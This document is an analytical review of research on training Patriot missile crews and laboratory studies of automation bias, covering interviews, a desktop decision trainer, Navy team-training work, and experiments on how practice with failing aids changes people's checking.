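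The Army tried one change of this kind in the 2006 software test, adding a Fire Coordination Center that could take over firing decisions from the battery's shelter. The new centre was similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley took this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. It was still unproven whether the centre would give a clearer picture fast enough. A much larger team, aboard Gettysburg, has since also misidentified a friendly aircraft and shot it down.

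Design and training also depend on each other. Hawley and colleagues wanted operators to trust the computer in situations where it was reliable and question it elsewhere. To teach that, trainers need to know where the computer fails, which they can learn only from extensive testing by the developers. The researchers wrote that the developers would also have to be "brutally honest" about the results.

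Even then, Hawley and colleagues wrote, it was "not clear" that well-prepared operators could make these judgements. They thought human limitations made it nearly impossible for people to compensate fully for an unreliable machine. So Hawley already had doubts about what training could achieve in 2006, when he was arguing for more of it, and by 2017 his doubts had grown stronger. He and his colleagues recommended training to manage a risk they did not expect to eliminate.

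Measuring how much each remedy would reduce that risk requires an experiment. Comparable crews would have to fight the same simulated battles, some after the new training, some with redesigned equipment and some with both. The 2006 test could not provide this comparison because it gave one poorly prepared unit new software and a new command post at the same time.

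## What crews and instructors say in interviews

Hawley's team judged Patriot training largely by watching it. In the following decade, psychologists from the Army Research Institute, a separate Army body that studies how soldiers learn and behave, interviewed the people who gave and received the training. Their interviews and observations supported the criticism that training favoured procedure over judgement. But the crews disagreed with their critics about trust in the machine. When asked to rank eight problems, most put ignorance of how the system works at the top and automation bias near the bottom.

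### Procedure first, judgement with experience

Before designing a computer-based trainer for decision-making, Graves and colleagues interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and another 30 in units and their headquarters. They also watched two certification events run by the Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting team, which tests battalions before they go overseas.

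Experts often told researchers that crews would make better decisions as they met more situations, but did not specify which situations or which skills these would build. The experts also rarely agreed on every aspect of how to reason through a simulated battle, and the researchers found no standard set of good practices. This complicates the coaching that Hawley's team wanted, because a coach has to be able to tell a crew what it should have noticed.

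The certification events included three or four air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a review. The people running the simulator were good at adding unexpected events, sometimes in response to what a crew had just said on the radio, but the researchers saw only one or two situations a day that called for a real decision, apart from choosing which task to do first. When a crew did badly, the evaluators reran the same battle or a close variant, and the crew tended to repeat its earlier steps instead of looking for a new solution.

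That count depends on how the researchers defined a decision. They used a scheme from education research that ranks analysing, evaluating and creating above remembering, understanding and applying. By this standard, a crew that recognises a dangerous track and correctly applies a rule has used only the lower skills. Some of the fast recognition that Klein attributes to experts might not count as a decision either.

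Procedural training also partly matches the job. Some deployments have such restrictive rules of engagement that crews follow fixed steps or ask permission instead of making their own choices. But the instructors knew of harder cases. In a second round of interviews, 26 experts helped the researchers identify nine situations that force a crew to think, such as a misclassified missile track or merging tracks of friendly and enemy aircraft.

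A battery trainer does much of the training in a battery, on top of other duties. Many of these trainers had little or no preparation for the role and relied on their own experience and whatever materials they could find or write. One was a specialist, a junior enlisted rank, chosen because of staff turnover and his "knack for teaching". Stallings, Graves and Blankenbeckler (2017), in a companion report, *What Do Trainers Need to Know to Train Higher-Order Thinking Skills?*, wrote that most instructors fall back on the techniques their own trainers used. This research led to an eight-hour course for trainers. The two reports share their authors and seem to draw on much the same visits, so their agreement adds little evidence.

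### Eight problems on cards

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers about supervisory control. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, the eight trainers 13.0 years and the four evaluators 10.2 years. Two more trainers, who averaged 6.5 years, explained how an air battle unfolds.

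Each interview began with a card-sorting task. The soldier ranked eight problems by how much each could harm the mission, then explained the ranking. The most harmful problem scored 8 and the least harmful scored 1. The results exclude three participants from the communications and launcher specialties.

| Problem | Median | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 8 | 6.9 | 2–8 | 1.6 |
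| Inability to combine critical information to maintain situation awareness | 6 | 5.6 | 2–8 | 1.5 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 6 | 5.1 | 1–8 | 2.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and ignoring the rest) | 5 | 4.8 | 1–8 | 2.1 |
| Insufficient mode awareness (losing track of what the system is doing) | 4 | 4.3 | 1–8 | 1.8 |
| Track identification when information conflicts | 4 | 3.8 | 1–7 | 2.0 |
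| Automation bias | 2 | 3.0 | 1–8 | 2.2 |
| Double-hatting (managing system settings and fire control at once) | 2 | 2.8 | 1–8 | 2.0 |

Poor understanding of the system had a median score of 8, so at least half the soldiers ranked it the worst of the eight problems. None ranked it the least serious. The soldiers disagreed most about automation bias. Its most common score was 1, the lowest, but at least one soldier ranked it the worst.

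The soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, especially on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Learning to interpret its behaviour took far more training than certification did. For example, an operator might know which settings to change after a particular message without knowing how the change would affect the system.

The order of the cards is hard to interpret because the soldiers seem to have used different criteria. Some judged how likely a problem was, and ranked mode awareness low because training already covered it. Others judged how serious a problem would be, and ranked it high because a lapse could damage the system or lead to a friendly-fire shootdown. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown involved such a lapse.

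Track identification also ranked low, largely because several people and sources normally help to identify a track. Soldiers expected trouble if the main communications failed or several urgent tasks arrived together. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position. Crews can be unprepared for difficult identifications even if they are right that identification usually goes well.

The choice of cards also limited the answers. The researchers took the eight problems from published studies, including Hawley's, and checked them with staff at the Air Defense School. No card covered vigilance, which had worried Major General Vane, or skill decay. Yet Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, had identified skill decay as one of three main concerns in earlier research on Patriot, along with operators' expertise and crew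 communication.

The soldiers gave 31 answers to an open question about which single skill would most improve supervisory control. Eight were about knowing and applying the system, seven about critical or adaptive thinking, six about learning and remembering material, and four about thinking faster. System knowledge still came first without a list to choose from, although the soldiers had already handled the cards, which may have influenced their answers.

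### Do crews underestimate automation bias?

Most soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply follow the system's recommendation to fire. The most experienced were less confident, and thought that operators could still rely on the system too much in other ways and that trainers had to guard continually against complacency.

The crews may be right that ignorance is a deeper fault than blind trust. Operators who don't know how the computer classifies tracks have little to check its answer against, so they may seem to trust it blindly when they have no grounds for doubt. Drzymala and colleagues lean towards this view, and their interviewees gave examples of how it could happen. A crew that has been poorly briefed on the threat, for instance, may not know that something in the area can interfere with the system, and so assume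 that the display is correct.

An earlier interview study, *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems* (Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues, 2015), similarly concluded that operators could pass certification without understanding the "why's" behind their actions. Two of the four researchers on the 2019 study had also worked on this one, so it is not an independent check. Hawley, the crews' best-known critic, agrees with them on this point. He explained in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* that his team had deliberately recommended developing "expertise" instead of "training".

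But people who trust a system too much may not notice that they do, because an operator who accepts a false label may not find out, like the crews who celebrated after the F/A-18 shootdown. Simulated battles can correct this only if they contain false labels and someone points out the ones a crew missed. Soldiers who still trusted the system too much without noticing would say that training had fixed the problem, as would soldiers for whom it really had. The low ranking therefore doesn't show which group the researchers interviewed.

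Warrant officers ranked automation bias higher than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better are more aware of the danger. This is plausible, since most warrant officer candidates in the Patriot force are experienced sergeants who then take a 35-week basic course. Stallings, Normand and colleagues (2018) collected data from 59 air defence warrant officers for *Developing Air Defense Artillery Warrant Officers' Cognitive Skills* and noted that these officers often build their skills informally, by doing their own research and asking more experienced colleagues.

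If knowing more does help crews see the danger of automation bias, both readings could be partly true. The lack of knowledge that crews ranked first would also explain why they ranked automation bias so low.

However, the groups differed in more than knowledge. The study lists no warrant officers among its 15 operators. The warrant officers interviewed mostly taught or evaluated crews, so they had spent more time watching other people's mistakes. The trainers' experience also went back, on average, to around the time of the 2003 shootdowns, and they may have remembered those more vividly than a lieutenant with three years in the job would. The groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparisons, so the higher ranking could be due to chance.

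To separate the two readings, researchers would have to watch crews deal with false labels. They could include a few false labels in simulated battles where most labels were correct, and test on another day whether each operator knew the check that would have exposed the false ones. If the operators who accepted a false label mostly did not know the check, ignorance would be the main fault, but if they knew it and did not use it even with time to spare, automation bias would be the better explanation. Researchers could then compare these results with the card rankings to see whether the soldiers least worried about automation bias were the most prone to it. They would also have to count how often each operator doubted a correct label, since someone who questioned everything would catch every false one.

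The interviews cannot replace such a test because they don't measure how often soldiers would catch an error. They do show how soldiers understand their work, which is useful to anyone designing a course for them. The researchers also made nine observations of training and after-action reviews, but the published paper does not analyse them separately, so its ranking is based entirely on opinion.

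None of the eight cards would have let a soldier say that selection mattered more than training, but measuring performance can reveal causes that the cards leave out. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found that a difference of one category on the armed forces' entrance aptitude test mattered at least as much as a year's experience or frequent training. Patriot has changed a great deal since then, and the finding may no longer hold.

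### Seven proposals for training

Drzymala and colleagues drew seven proposals from the interviews and did not rank them:

| Proposed measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Develop standard measures of supervisory control skills | Evaluations mostly score outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed a missile or avoided hitting a friendly aircraft |
| Teach why the system does something, including its limits, as well as how to operate it | Incomplete understanding of the system, and the automation bias that can follow from it |
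| Help operators form an early mental model of how the system, crew and chain of command fit together | Poor understanding of one's own role |
| Have teams talk through scenarios away from the consoles | Difficulty foreseeing the indirect effects of an action, which soldiers called "third and fourth order effects" |
| Teach crew resource management before air battle exercises | Crews work out how to coordinate by trial and error |
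| Teach which data and messages contribute to situation awareness, and where they come from | Inability to combine critical information |
| Train crew members in one another's roles before deployment | Double-hatting, which soldiers saw as inevitable |

The first proposal would help with the weakness of the "Go" rating in air battles, but evaluators would need to agree on which observable actions count as careful checking of a track. The interviews suggest this will be difficult, because some soldiers said evaluators observed situation awareness directly, while others said evaluators could only infer it.

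Discussing scenarios away from the consoles could be the easiest measure to adopt, since it needs no simulator time. Crew resource management might save time, because the researchers argue that new crews would certify sooner if they did not have to discover good teamwork for themselves. They did not test this or any of the other proposals.

All seven proposals are reasonable responses to what the soldiers said, but they depend on the soldiers being right. The proposals treat automation bias mainly as a lack of knowledge, and none specifically calls for exercises in which the system is wrong and the crew has to notice. If operators accept false labels that they know how to check, explaining the system better will not be enough.

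None of the proposals deals directly with vigilance, although the researchers count it among the six key skills for the job. They say that crews can seldom practise it at home because crews rarely watch the displays for long until they deploy, when an operator may be on duty for 12 to 24 hours. More experienced soldiers told the researchers that operators rely more on the automation as their attention fades. A crew member who sincerely ranks automation bias last in an interview might therefore still show it at the end of a long shift.

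## Trials of new training with serving crews

The soldiers and instructors whom Army psychologists interviewed had many ideas for better training. The Army Research Institute turned one of these ideas into the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop computer program that gives new tactical control officers and assistants practice in difficult decisions. Graves and colleagues tested it on 20 soldiers, who felt afterwards that their skills had improved, but it remained unknown whether they would make better decisions in an air battle. US Navy researchers studying team decisions came closer to answering that kind of question, because they scored teams in simulated battles and included control teams.

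### Turning experts' hard cases into lessons

The trainer is built around the nine situations that the researchers collected from 26 experts. The experts included eleven students and trainers from the master gunner course, several warrant officers with long experience at the consoles, and two civilians who worked on a tabletop Patriot simulator. Some situations came from a single person, so the researchers checked with others that these were plausible.

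Two of the nine are about equipment, for example deciding whether a fault is serious enough to fix during a battle. Four are attacks that are hard to sort out, such as a swarm of drones or several types of ballistic missile arriving with aircraft. In the other three, the display may mislead the crew. It may show a misclassified track, an enemy aircraft whose track merges with a friendly one, or something else labelled as an anti-radiation missile. The computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003.

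Real Patriot scenarios are classified, so the researchers wrote a fictional one. A country called Nordland has seized a province from an American ally, and a Patriot battery is protecting an area where friendly ground troops assemble. The map shows eastern Alabama and western Georgia. Nordland's weapons are mostly Cold War models whose capabilities the researchers could look up in open sources.

The trainee sees a series of still pictures of a radar screen. Each track has a symbol and a number and moves slightly from one picture to the next, with missiles moving further than aircraft. A separate page lists the relevant facts under headings that soldiers already know from Army planning: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, and time. The trainee chooses what to do, often by ranking three actions or threats, and then marks the facts that most influenced the choice.

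The program leaves out two difficult parts of the real job. It has no time pressure, because the researchers wanted trainees to learn to decide well before they learned to decide quickly. Trainees also don't have to look for information, which in the shelter means working through switches and tabs while the battle continues. Both simplifications make sense for beginners, but a program that always displays a track's data can't teach a crew to look for it, and in the F/A-18 shootdown no one looked at the data in time.

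The five modules give less help as they become harder. In the first, the trainee makes three decisions and hears an expert's reasoning after each. The second has four decisions and lets a trainee with a low score try again. In the three advanced modules, the trainee makes several decisions before getting direct feedback, and a poor choice can lead to a catastrophe later in the scenario. The trainee can then go back and reconsider.

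### The first module, step by step

The first module opens with an anomalous ballistic missile track. The air defence warning is white, meaning an attack is unlikely, and the weapons control status is "weapons hold", the strictest setting.

Judging a doubtful missile track is a particularly useful exercise. According to Graves and colleagues, air defence units engage ballistic missiles based on their classification, without the separate identification they need for an aircraft. If the computer misclassifies an object as a ballistic missile, the crew can't count on a "friendly" label to reveal the mistake.

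Trainees may choose one or more of five actions in response to the track. In the trial, 14 soldiers chose to put an engagement hold on it, 14 to report the anomaly, nine to ask the battalion's control post to verify the track, four to wait and watch, and one to set it for automatic engagement. Most said the track's own data had influenced them, and 12 also cited the white warning.

An unknown track appears next. Eighteen soldiers asked the battalion to verify it, and two labelled it hostile. The warning then changes to yellow, meaning that an attack is probable, and three unidentified aircraft appear that do not answer interrogation. Eighteen soldiers again asked for verification, and 18 chose to keep watching. When asked what kind of aircraft these were, nearly all the soldiers guessed some type of drone, and none chose the option that it was impossible to determine.

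The soldiers answered carefully, but the module made that easy because its rules discourage firing and the soldiers could consult the battalion. The crew that shot down the Tornado had far more reason to fire. Even in the module's easy conditions, the soldiers did worst on the anomalous missile track, averaging 69 percent of the available points, compared with 79 percent for the unknown track and 81 percent for the three aircraft.

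The trainer also includes cases where hesitation is dangerous. In the second advanced module, ten ballistic missiles approach while the battery's identification equipment is degraded. Thirteen soldiers chose to engage the first seven missiles, but three wanted to wait for the equipment to confirm that all ten were hostile. A ballistic missile has no transponder, so waiting would have gained them nothing. Including both kinds of case strengthens the program, because a trainee can't do well by always holding fire.

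### Scoring a decision that has no correct answer

Four experts worked through the scenarios and agreed on a response to each problem: the manager of the Top Gun course, an instructor from the warrant officer course, an instructor from the master gunner course, and a recent warrant officer graduate. The program measures how far a trainee's response is from theirs. The researchers did not try to define a correct response because the experts sometimes disagreed about the best one.

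When trainees rank three options out of five, the program gives the options they ranked the numbers 1 to 3 and gives each remaining option a 4. It subtracts the experts' number for each option from the trainee's, squares the difference and adds up the results. The researchers give this example:

| Option | Experts | Trainee 1 | Trainee 2 | Trainee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
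| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total deviation | 0 | 24 | 2 | 8 |

The worst possible total in this example is 26. The program adds up each trainee's deviations over a whole scenario and shows the trainee a rating of "similar" to the experts if the sum is below 20 percent of the worst possible total, "related" if it is below 50 percent, and "dissimilar" otherwise. If the example were a complete scenario, Trainee 2 would be rated similar, Trainee 3 related and Trainee 1 dissimilar.

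Trainee 3 picked the same three options as the experts but in reverse order. If the options were incoming threats and the battery could engage only one in time, this trainee would have chosen the wrong one. "Related" seems too mild a description of that mistake.

Some soldiers argued with the experts' answers. In the advanced modules, the experts were much more worried than some trainees about a swarm of Harpy drones, which attack radars, and two soldiers became visibly frustrated. Another soldier said some of his answers differed because his battery had its own procedures. Graves and colleagues thought an instructor could turn such disagreements into a useful discussion. That is a good way to teach with the program, but the disagreements make the score harder to interpret, since a low one may reflect either poor judgement or a different local rule.

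### The trial at Fort Bragg

The 20 soldiers came from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Sixteen were enlisted console operators and four were warrant officers. Thirteen were serving as tactical control assistants, and 11 had been in their current job for six months or less. No lieutenants took part, although tactical control officers are usually lieutenants.

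The soldiers sat in a classroom with laptops and headphones. They filled in a questionnaire about their previous training, completed the five modules and then answered two more questionnaires. The session took up to three hours, and the modules took an average of two hours and 13 minutes.

| Module | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 76% | 38% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 64% | 29% | 100% |
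| Advanced 1 | 53% | 22% | 78% |
| Advanced 2 | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Advanced 3 | 48% | 0% | 93% |

The researchers concluded that the program could challenge soldiers who already had some training in decision-making. The scores support this, but they don't show whether anyone learned anything, because each stage was harder than the one before and came with less help. The small recovery in the last module is also doubtful, because the researchers calculated the percentage out of 15, although the module's three problems have 19 scored items. Out of 19, the average would be 39 percent.

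In the first questionnaire, 15 of the 20 soldiers said their unit's training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures, as critics had claimed. But 14 also said it often or always required them to analyse information to deal with misclassified tracks. This was much more practice than the researchers had expected after watching certification events elsewhere. They suggested that the brigade's commanders might have emphasised these skills, but they had not watched the brigade train and couldn't check.

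### What the soldiers' self-ratings can show

After the modules, the soldiers rated their skills on a scale from 0 ("no experience") to 7 ("can train others"). They gave a "before" and an "after" rating on the same form, so both ratings date from after the training. Eighteen soldiers' ratings went into the analysis:

| Skill | Before | After | Gain | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
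| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation | 4.44 | 5.22 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Setting engagement priorities | 4.28 | 5.06 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Reviewing and modifying priorities | 3.94 | 4.67 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Acting on misclassified tracks | 3.72 | 4.33 | 0.61 | No |
| Anticipating the need to change system settings | 4.00 | 4.56 | 0.56 | No |
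| Anticipating air-launched missiles | 4.78 | 5.33 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Anticipating the sequence of an attack | 4.28 | 4.83 | 0.55 | No |
| Anticipating that a track will separate | 4.72 | 5.22 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Anticipating jamming | 4.56 | 5.06 | 0.50 | No |
| Countering an attack on the battery itself | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 | No |

The improvement was statistically significant in six of the eleven areas. Dealing with misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, narrowly missed the usual threshold. Its average gain was larger than in two areas that passed, so the division between the six and the other five means little. With eleven separate tests, chance alone can also produce a significant result. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and none of the eleven improvements would be significant after it.

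The larger problem is that the ratings measure how soldiers felt about their skills. Soldiers were asked to what degree the trainer had improved their understanding, which implies that it had. After two hours on the program, they may also have felt that they should have gained something, and they could show a gain by rating their earlier skill lower. Asking for both ratings afterwards does have an advantage, because soldiers who have just struggled with hard problems may judge their earlier ability more realistically.

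Without a comparison group, the trial also can't show whether the program caused this perceived gain. Two hours on an ordinary simulator, or spent talking through the same problems with an experienced warrant officer, might have had the same effect. Because no one tested the soldiers later, it is unknown whether the gain lasted or carried over to a Patriot console, where they would have to find the data, work with a partner and decide within seconds. Soldiers could also become more confident without becoming more skilled, and an operator who overestimates his ability to spot a false label may check fewer labels.

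Graves and colleagues wrote that they could not say definitively that the soldiers' performance in operations had improved, and they recommended a longer study with more soldiers from several units. They had relied on self-ratings because studying later performance would have required tracking the participants and testing them again.

A smaller experiment could have been more informative if half the crews had used the trainer while the other half spent the same number of hours on ordinary practice. A few weeks later, evaluators who did not know which crews had used the trainer could have scored all of them in simulated battles, ideally with standard measures like those Drzymala and colleagues have since proposed.

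### Did the Army adopt the trainer?

The researchers briefed the leaders of the Air Defense School in October 2016 and demonstrated the program at the Pentagon in May 2017. They gave copies to the school, instructors on the warrant officers' advanced course, the 108th Brigade, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, and the simulator operators on the Army's evaluation team.

In a 2019 article in Fires, the Army's journal for artillery and air defence, Graves and Chief Warrant Officer Eric Maule wrote that the institute planned to put an updated version of the training program on an Army website early that year. They also identified a shortcoming in the original, which showed trainees what experts would decide but did not go deeply into how experts perceive and interpret a situation before they decide. The follow-up research was meant to address this.

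The Army made the trainer available and thought it worth improving, but that does not show that battalions used it regularly. There are reasons to expect that many would not. An optional program competes for time with the tasks a crew needs for its next certification. School courses had little room either. An analysis of lesson descriptions reported in Fires found that the basic course for Patriot warrant officers devoted about 5 percent of its time to developing cognitive skills such as planning and decision-making, and their advanced course about 9 percent.

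The institute was also working on a test that would let air defence warrant officers compare their decisions with those of their peers. It could show officers where their thinking is unusual. But if most officers trust a certain kind of label too readily, the test would make that habit look normal.

### The Navy's work on teams

The Patriot trainer is for one person at a laptop, but after Vincennes the Navy concentrated on the team, because a captain relies on what other people report. In its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, it studied how crews in a combat information centre make decisions and how to train them. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that situation awareness was the key to good decisions, and that it depended on technical and tactical expertise that better displays could not replace. It also concluded that Aegis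 operators had to learn to adapt when routine drills did not fit, and that ships had to train teams as well as individuals.

These conclusions closely match what Hawley and Mares wanted for Patriot, and they were using the Navy's experience to support their own case. They do not report how much any particular training method helped.

The Navy's researchers worked on several methods. In team self-correction, an instructor guides a crew as it reviews its own exercise and works out what its members should have told one another. In stress exposure training, people learn how stress affects them and then practise their tasks under increasing pressure. Adaptive coordination training teaches a team to change how it communicates as the workload rises. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, a chapter from this programme, describes the aim as helping teams keep performing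 well under a wide range of stressful conditions.

Adaptive coordination is easiest to see in how information reaches the captain. In a quiet period, the captain can ask whether an aircraft has answered an interrogation, and an operator can check. During an attack, the captain may not have time to ask, or may not think to. An effective team then sends information before anyone requests it, so the operator would report a friendly reply as soon as it appeared. To do this well, team members need a shared understanding of the situation and of what each of them needs to know. Otherwise, they add unneeded radio traffic when the captain has the least time to listen.

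Researchers tested this kind of training on teams in simulated Aegis combat centres. In the master's thesis *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994), Green, a serving naval officer, examined whether the training improved teams' performance in tactical scenarios.

The Navy also developed a way of scoring teams that suits air defence well. At a school for surface warfare officers, six-person teams of experienced officers fought four 30-minute air battles set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers scheduled events at known times in each battle and listed in advance how they expected the team to respond to each one. An observer could then record whether someone had passed on information when it mattered, whatever the outcome of the battle. Four of the teams formed a control group.

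### How the Army and Navy evidence compares

The Navy's approach tests training better than the one at Fort Bragg because observers recorded what teams did, whereas the Army's claim of improvement depended on soldiers' assessments of themselves. Control teams also help to separate the effect of new training from that of practising more battles. Patriot evaluators could likewise score certification battles by recording what crews do.

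A team can exchange information promptly and still agree on the wrong target, as the Patriot crews did with Lieutenant White's jet. Experiments on teams also need many participants, because the members of a team affect one another. Four teams of six involve 24 officers but provide only four independent results, so one unusually good or bad team can change the average considerably.

The 108th Brigade's soldiers tried the trainer while serving in Patriot units, but mostly worked alone. The Navy's officers worked in teams at a school, before joining their ships and crews. Neither setting shows how a crew that has trained together performs months later, when some members have left and the rest are tired.

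The sailors in Gettysburg's strike group, for example, had trained and certified in forceful backup but did not apply it as expected on the night of the shootdown. A trial in a classroom simulator, where everyone can hear each other and the equipment works, would probably have made such a team look better than it was.

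## Laboratory experiments on training against automation bias

The trial at Fort Bragg did not show whether the Patriot trainer had made soldiers better at catching the computer's mistakes. Laboratory psychologists can measure this more directly, because they can make an automated aid fail at a chosen moment and count how many people notice. They have tested several remedies for automation bias, mostly on students who had only just learned a simulated task.

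### What an imperfect aid does to its users

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulation. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

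Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although a look at the gauges or map would have exposed each one.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid helped them more often than it misled them, so removing it would have lowered their total score, and air defence involves the same trade-off.

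### Explaining the errors and ordering people to check

In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of task and varied what they were told beforehand. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. The third group was also told they must check, and learned how people come to rely too much on such aids, what two kinds of error this causes, and how to prevent them.

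| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Compared with the "can check" training, it reduced commission errors by about a third, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is a fairly large effect for a spoken briefing, but students who received the explanation still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Showing half of all the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid had no detectable effect.

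None of the training reduced omission errors, although the explanation covered them too. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction draws a person's attention to something they can check, whereas they have to remember to look when the aid gives no prompt.

The result partly supports the Patriot soldiers who ranked automation bias low because their training had stressed its consequences heavily, since it shows that explaining the bias can help. But the students began the task soon after their briefing, while a soldier may have heard the warning months before a long shift on deployment. Skitka also does not report whether the students who heard the explanation rejected more of the aid's correct instructions, a mistake that could let a real missile through in an air battle.

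### A second crew member

The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for other duties. Both were responsible for noticing events.

The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

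People often make less effort when they share responsibility, so adding a second person may not double the chance that someone notices a problem. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Each member of a Patriot crew could similarly assume that the other has checked a track.

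However, the experiment is a weak test of a trained crew because the co-pilots had arithmetic to do and nobody had taught the pairs how to divide up the checking or challenge each other. With 48 pairs, Skitka could also have missed a modest benefit. The result is a reason to doubt that adding a person helps by itself, but it is little evidence about the effect of training in crew resource management.

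### Accountability

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They imposed extra accountability on some of the pilots, but this had no significant effect on their performance.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked through the results afterwards. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

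Skitka's first experiment has a similar ambiguity. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour.

If the feeling does cause the checking, an organisation would have to create that feeling through the way people work. For example, a commander could routinely ask a tactical control officer to explain the evidence for a classification, even when the classification was right. This is much closer to what the careful pilots described than a threat of punishment after a shootdown. Patriot crews already answer for what they fire at, so another formal rule might add as little as one did in the cockpit.

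### Practice with an aid that fails

In a series of experiments, engineering students in Berlin performed a more demanding task, supervising the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, each of which stayed on screen for only ten seconds.

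In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether practice with missed alarms would make people monitor the system more closely. The 24 students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with a diagnostic aid. All were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of the ten practice faults. The experimenter told these students which faults they had overlooked.

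In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with missed alarms. The difference is very large, although the 18 percent represents only two people out of eleven.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the gap almost vanished. The students without the special practice now overlooked it 22 percent of the time. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the practice. A training exercise can give a Patriot crew that first failure without the risk of a real shootdown.

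Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied the other kind of error with 88 students. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and were warned to check every diagnosis from the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure of the aid (4.5 percent) accepted its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20 percent). The early failure also reduced students' trust in the aid. Their trust recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses, but they kept checking carefully. In the groups that worked longest, students who had experienced the early failure looked up 97 percent of the relevant data before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others,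 and did not take significantly longer.

This suggests that a crew can learn to check the computer without becoming permanently suspicious of it. But the session lasted about two hours, and a Patriot crew would need to keep up the habit through weeks of uneventful shifts.

### Protection against only one kind of failure

Practice with missed alarms did not protect the students in Bahner's experiment against a wrong diagnosis. At the end of their test, the aid correctly reported a fault but misidentified it. Seventy-four percent of the students followed its advice, and the rate was almost the same with or without the practice.

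An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. They apparently learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but not its other functions.

Forty-five people trained on a similar simulation and returned a week later for a test. Those who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

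Questioning a wrong diagnosis and searching for a missed fault seem to be separate habits. An aid can also raise false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking no precautions while the system is silent).

*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* (2026) tested how people respond to aids that make different kinds of error. According to the medical education site Omnicuris, which summarises what appears to be the same experiment, people complied more with an aid that tended to miss hazards and relied more on one that tended to raise false alarms. This is reasonable, because an alarm deserves attention if the aid seldom raises false ones, and an aid that reacts to everything has probably missed nothing when it is silent. However, a crew that practised only with false missile tracks could learn to put too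 much trust in a screen that shows no threats.

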